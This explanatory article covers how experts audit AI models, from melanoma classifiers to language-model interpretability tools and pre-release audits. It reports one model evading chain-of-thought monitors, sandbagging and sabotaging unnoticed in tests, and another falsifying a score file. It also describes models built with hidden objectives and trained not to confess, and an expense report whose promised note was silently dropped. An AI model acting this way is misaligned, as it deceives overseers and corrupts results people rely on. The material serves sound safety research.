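Physicians can also identify a cue without first judging whether it is reasonable. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this approach in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023) to audit five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps for the public, two came from academic research, and one was the team's imitation of a competition winner.

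For each classifier, the researchers trained a program that takes a picture of a skin spot and produces two altered versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one it labels malignant. They designed the training to make the program change only features that affect the classifier's output. Dermatologists discarded pictures with visible defects. Two dermatologists then examined the remaining pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they recorded which picture looked more like melanoma and then listed every difference. The researchers totalled the answers over thousands of pictures.

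Darker pigment in the spot was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers. It nearly always made the classifier more likely to predict melanoma, which agrees with how dermatologists judge such spots. The exception was ModelDerm, where darker pigment made a prediction of a harmless spot more likely on pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. ModelDerm had never been trained on pictures of that type. The audit also found cues with no obvious medical justification, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

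A saliency map would have been a poor way to find these cues, because pigment, texture and colour balance overlap in the same part of the picture and a highlighted spot could reflect any of them. The paired pictures separate these properties, and the dermatologists only had to describe a difference before anyone asked whether it was a good reason for a diagnosis. This makes a reviewer less likely to assume that the network relied on a sensible feature.

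The method can still miss a cue. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that dermatologists may overlook a subtle change that has a large effect on a prediction. The program that generates the pictures may also be poor at producing certain changes, and the dermatologists can't spot a cue that never appears in a pair. For the same reason, the number of pairs in which a cue appears is only a rough guide to how much it matters. The researchers didn't plant any known cues, so they couldn't measure what share of cues the audit detects.

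Such audits can leave most of a network's performance unexplained. Researchers developed a later method, called DREAM, and used it to look for the signals that networks use to recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and sex from pictures of skin. According to the abstract on a Stanford University profile page, those signals accounted for about 15% of the networks' performance on the X-rays and 42% on the skin pictures. Recognising race from an X-ray is an unusual task because doctors don't know how to do it themselves, so a network that diagnoses disease may be easier to explain.

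## What can experts inspect in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Unlike an image classifier, which does one task, such as detecting melanoma, the same language model may write a discharge letter, a contract or a computer program. Experts can't review it term by term, because it has no short list of named inputs. Its inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the effect of a token depends on the text around it. The number 40 may be a patient's age in one sentence and a breathing rate in the next, so no single graph can show what it contributes. Reading all the weights is also impractical. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion of them, and at one second each a reviewer would need about 2,200 years.

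Reviewers can read the reasoning a model writes, look for recognisable concepts in its internal activity, or test its behaviour for hidden faults.

### Does the written reasoning mention what mattered?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor can follow a model's written reasoning about a patient without knowing any machine learning. But the chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the answer.

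Researchers test this by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user favours it. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer and compute

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Another 2025 study, led by Chen at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as reported by Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 percentage points, so the rate depends heavily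 on the hints and on how researchers score the reasoning.

Young then tested twelve models with published weights, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 changed answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers misses most of them.

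Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, shortcuts will be hard to find by reading a model's reasoning, because a shortcut usually leads to the right answer on test data, as a helpful hint does. Experts also can't treat long reasoning as a sign of faithfulness, because the Anthropic team found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer.

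A reviewer with many transcripts can find a shortcut even if some of them omit it. If the reasoning mentions the shortcut in 25% of the cases it affects, and the omissions are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten affected transcripts mentions it. If the reasoning mentions it in only 2% of those cases, the chance falls to 18%, and the reviewer would need about 150 affected transcripts to raise it to 95%.

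Tests with planted hints measure only one aspect of faithfulness, as Chua and Evans point out. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need that part of the text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on ordinary questions without hints. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether drug A is safer than drug B, and yes again when asked whether drug B is safer than drug A, with a sensible argument each time. A doctor who read only one of these arguments would have no reason to object. Reasoning models were generally more faithful in this study, but not entirely.

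### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers also use programs to read the model's reasoning and flag misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths.

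OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text and inferred that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that take little reasoning.

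These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better behaviour, but if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

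Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this did not necessarily make Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

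### Turning internal activity into labelled features

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in this list usually has no clear meaning, because many concepts share the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them:

1. Researchers run the model on many texts and record the activations at one layer.
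2. An encoder turns each activation x into a much longer list z, whose entries are called features.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from z.
4. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the features, so that only a few are active at once.
5. A person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and gives it a label.

The calculation is

zᵢ = max(0, (W(x − b₁) + b₂)ᵢ)

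x′ = b₃ + Σ zᵢdᵢ

loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σ zᵢ

where W, the b's and the directions dᵢ are learned, and λ sets how strongly training favours short explanations. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies this to a model that reads chains of amino acids instead of words. The autoencoder turns 320 numbers into 10,240 features. At a minute each, a biologist would need 171 hours to look at all of them, and that is for one layer of a very small model.

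A feature's label can fit the passages where the feature has its highest values and still be wrong. Suppose the top 20 passages all mention chest pain, so a reviewer labels the feature "chest pain". If the feature is active in 1,000 passages and only 300 of them mention chest pain, it responds to something broader, perhaps emergency departments. Reviewers should test a label on new passages, including ones with low values. They can also set the feature to zero and see whether the model's answers about chest pain change while other answers stay the same. If the answers about chest pain don't change, the feature may be a by-product that the model doesn't use, even if the label fits the passages.

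The features leave out anything the decoder fails to reconstruct, so a reviewer who reads every feature's label can still miss part of the computation.

### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues avoid the labelling step in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in an activation would alter what the model writes, now or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get one matrix J per layer:

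J = average of ∂h(final layer, this or a later token) / ∂h(this layer, this token)

word scores = softmax( U · norm(J · h) )

Here h is the activation, and U is the table the model uses to convert its last activation into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, even if the model never writes them. Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to use a word from an effect specific to one sentence.

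Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether these words affect the model's answers. When Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. This is much better evidence than a plausible label alone, because the answers changed as we would expect if the labels were correct.

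The same account shows that the lens can miss some of a model's processing. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language of a Spanish passage as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The patterns that the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A learned association like the one between asthma and low risk might work in the same automatic way, and experts using the lens would see nothing to object to. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable.

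In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. The edit was visible without the lens. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic reads "realistic" as a probable sign that the model meant the numbers to look genuine. That reading is reasonable, but the word has other possible meanings, and reviewers who know what the model did will tend to choose the one that fits.

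A model trained to sabotage code is a fairer test. Even on ordinary requests where its output looked unremarkable, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". It showed nothing similar in an unmodified model. A reviewer reading these words would have been warned before any sabotage appeared.

### Audits of models with a planted fault

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score its answers and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four auditing teams found the objective without being told what it was. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

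People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, including constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some copies on 3,000 example conversations showing a behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained every copy not to confess to its behaviour, using a milder and a stricter method, which produced 56 models.

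The investigator could chat with each model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Internal activity shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Model completes many answers that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
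| Model writes the user's messages, from many starting points | 53.2% |
| Model continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal activity. Each uses another language model to prepare many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, although they raised success from 1 to 8 of 16 runs on one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. With two of the prompting tools, the investigator found that bias in 15 of 16 runs.

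The investigator sometimes had the evidence but failed to recognise it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another model grew increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The Petri reports described this change directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. Doctors reading a graph also have difficulty thinking of the right explanation when they don't know that a laboratory test has changed.

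Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stricter training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the second group. Nobody knows which group is more like a fault that arises by accident, and none of the 14 behaviours is a mistaken belief about medicine or law.

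### What developers inspect before release

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on its safety tests, Anthropic says it "experimented with" sparse autoencoder features and other ways of examining internal activity. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, lists feature labels for the later Claude Mythos Preview, such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A label like the second describes the texts in which a feature is active and is not evidence that the model feels guilt.

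Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that one part of the tool translates an activation into a short description and another part recovers the activation from that description alone. Good recovery shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every phrase in it is true.

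For Opus 5, a Claude-based investigator searched transcripts that monitoring programs had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, for activity that conflicted with the written reasoning or went beyond it. Claude grouped the findings into themes, which people then reviewed. In one case, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would charge the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At that point the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report included the doubled total but didn't note the overlap.

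An accountant could have caught the doubled total by checking the report, and anyone could have seen that the promised note was missing. The internal description adds a possible reason, which could help developers find the same problem in other tasks. The search covered flagged transcripts, so it can't show how common such cases are in normal use. An investigator from the same family as the model may also share some of its blind spots.

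Anthropic judges the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its models to be very low. For Opus 5, it reasons that the model is no more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5, doesn't appear less well aligned, and shows no covert abilities that would lower confidence in the assessment. It doesn't cite its findings about the model's internals in that reasoning, but reports them in a section on whether the behavioural tests can be trusted. They therefore seem to serve as a check on other evidence rather than as the basis for release. OpenAI's overview of Astra, which summarises a longer system card, describes behavioural tests and monitoring but no examination of internal features.

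### Who is the expert?

For a hidden objective, the relevant expert is usually someone who knows how developers train and score language models. For the doubled expense it is an accountant, and for a subtle preference in foreign policy it may be a diplomat. No single team has all this knowledge, so developers would have to choose reviewers for particular uses of a model.

Published cases of physicians or lawyers judging a language model's internal features one by one seem to be rare. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains the use of sparse autoencoders in medicine. In biology, researchers have compared features with known facts. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* does this for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, as part of a study of how to separate real large changes in a genome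 from false detections. The study measured whether each feature was associated more with real or false detections and compared the features with 15 biologically relevant properties. This can confirm that a feature matches something known, but a biologist would have to investigate whether a feature with no match is a shortcut or a discovery.

A physician can also test a medical language model without looking inside it. To check for the asthma fault, they could write pairs of pneumonia cases that differ only in whether the patient has asthma and compare the model's advice. If the model recommends home treatment more often for the asthmatics, it has the fault, even if its reasoning cites only age and normal blood pressure. Somebody has to think of asthma before running this test, whereas doctors reviewing a GA2M could find the asthma term by reading down a list of 56 terms.
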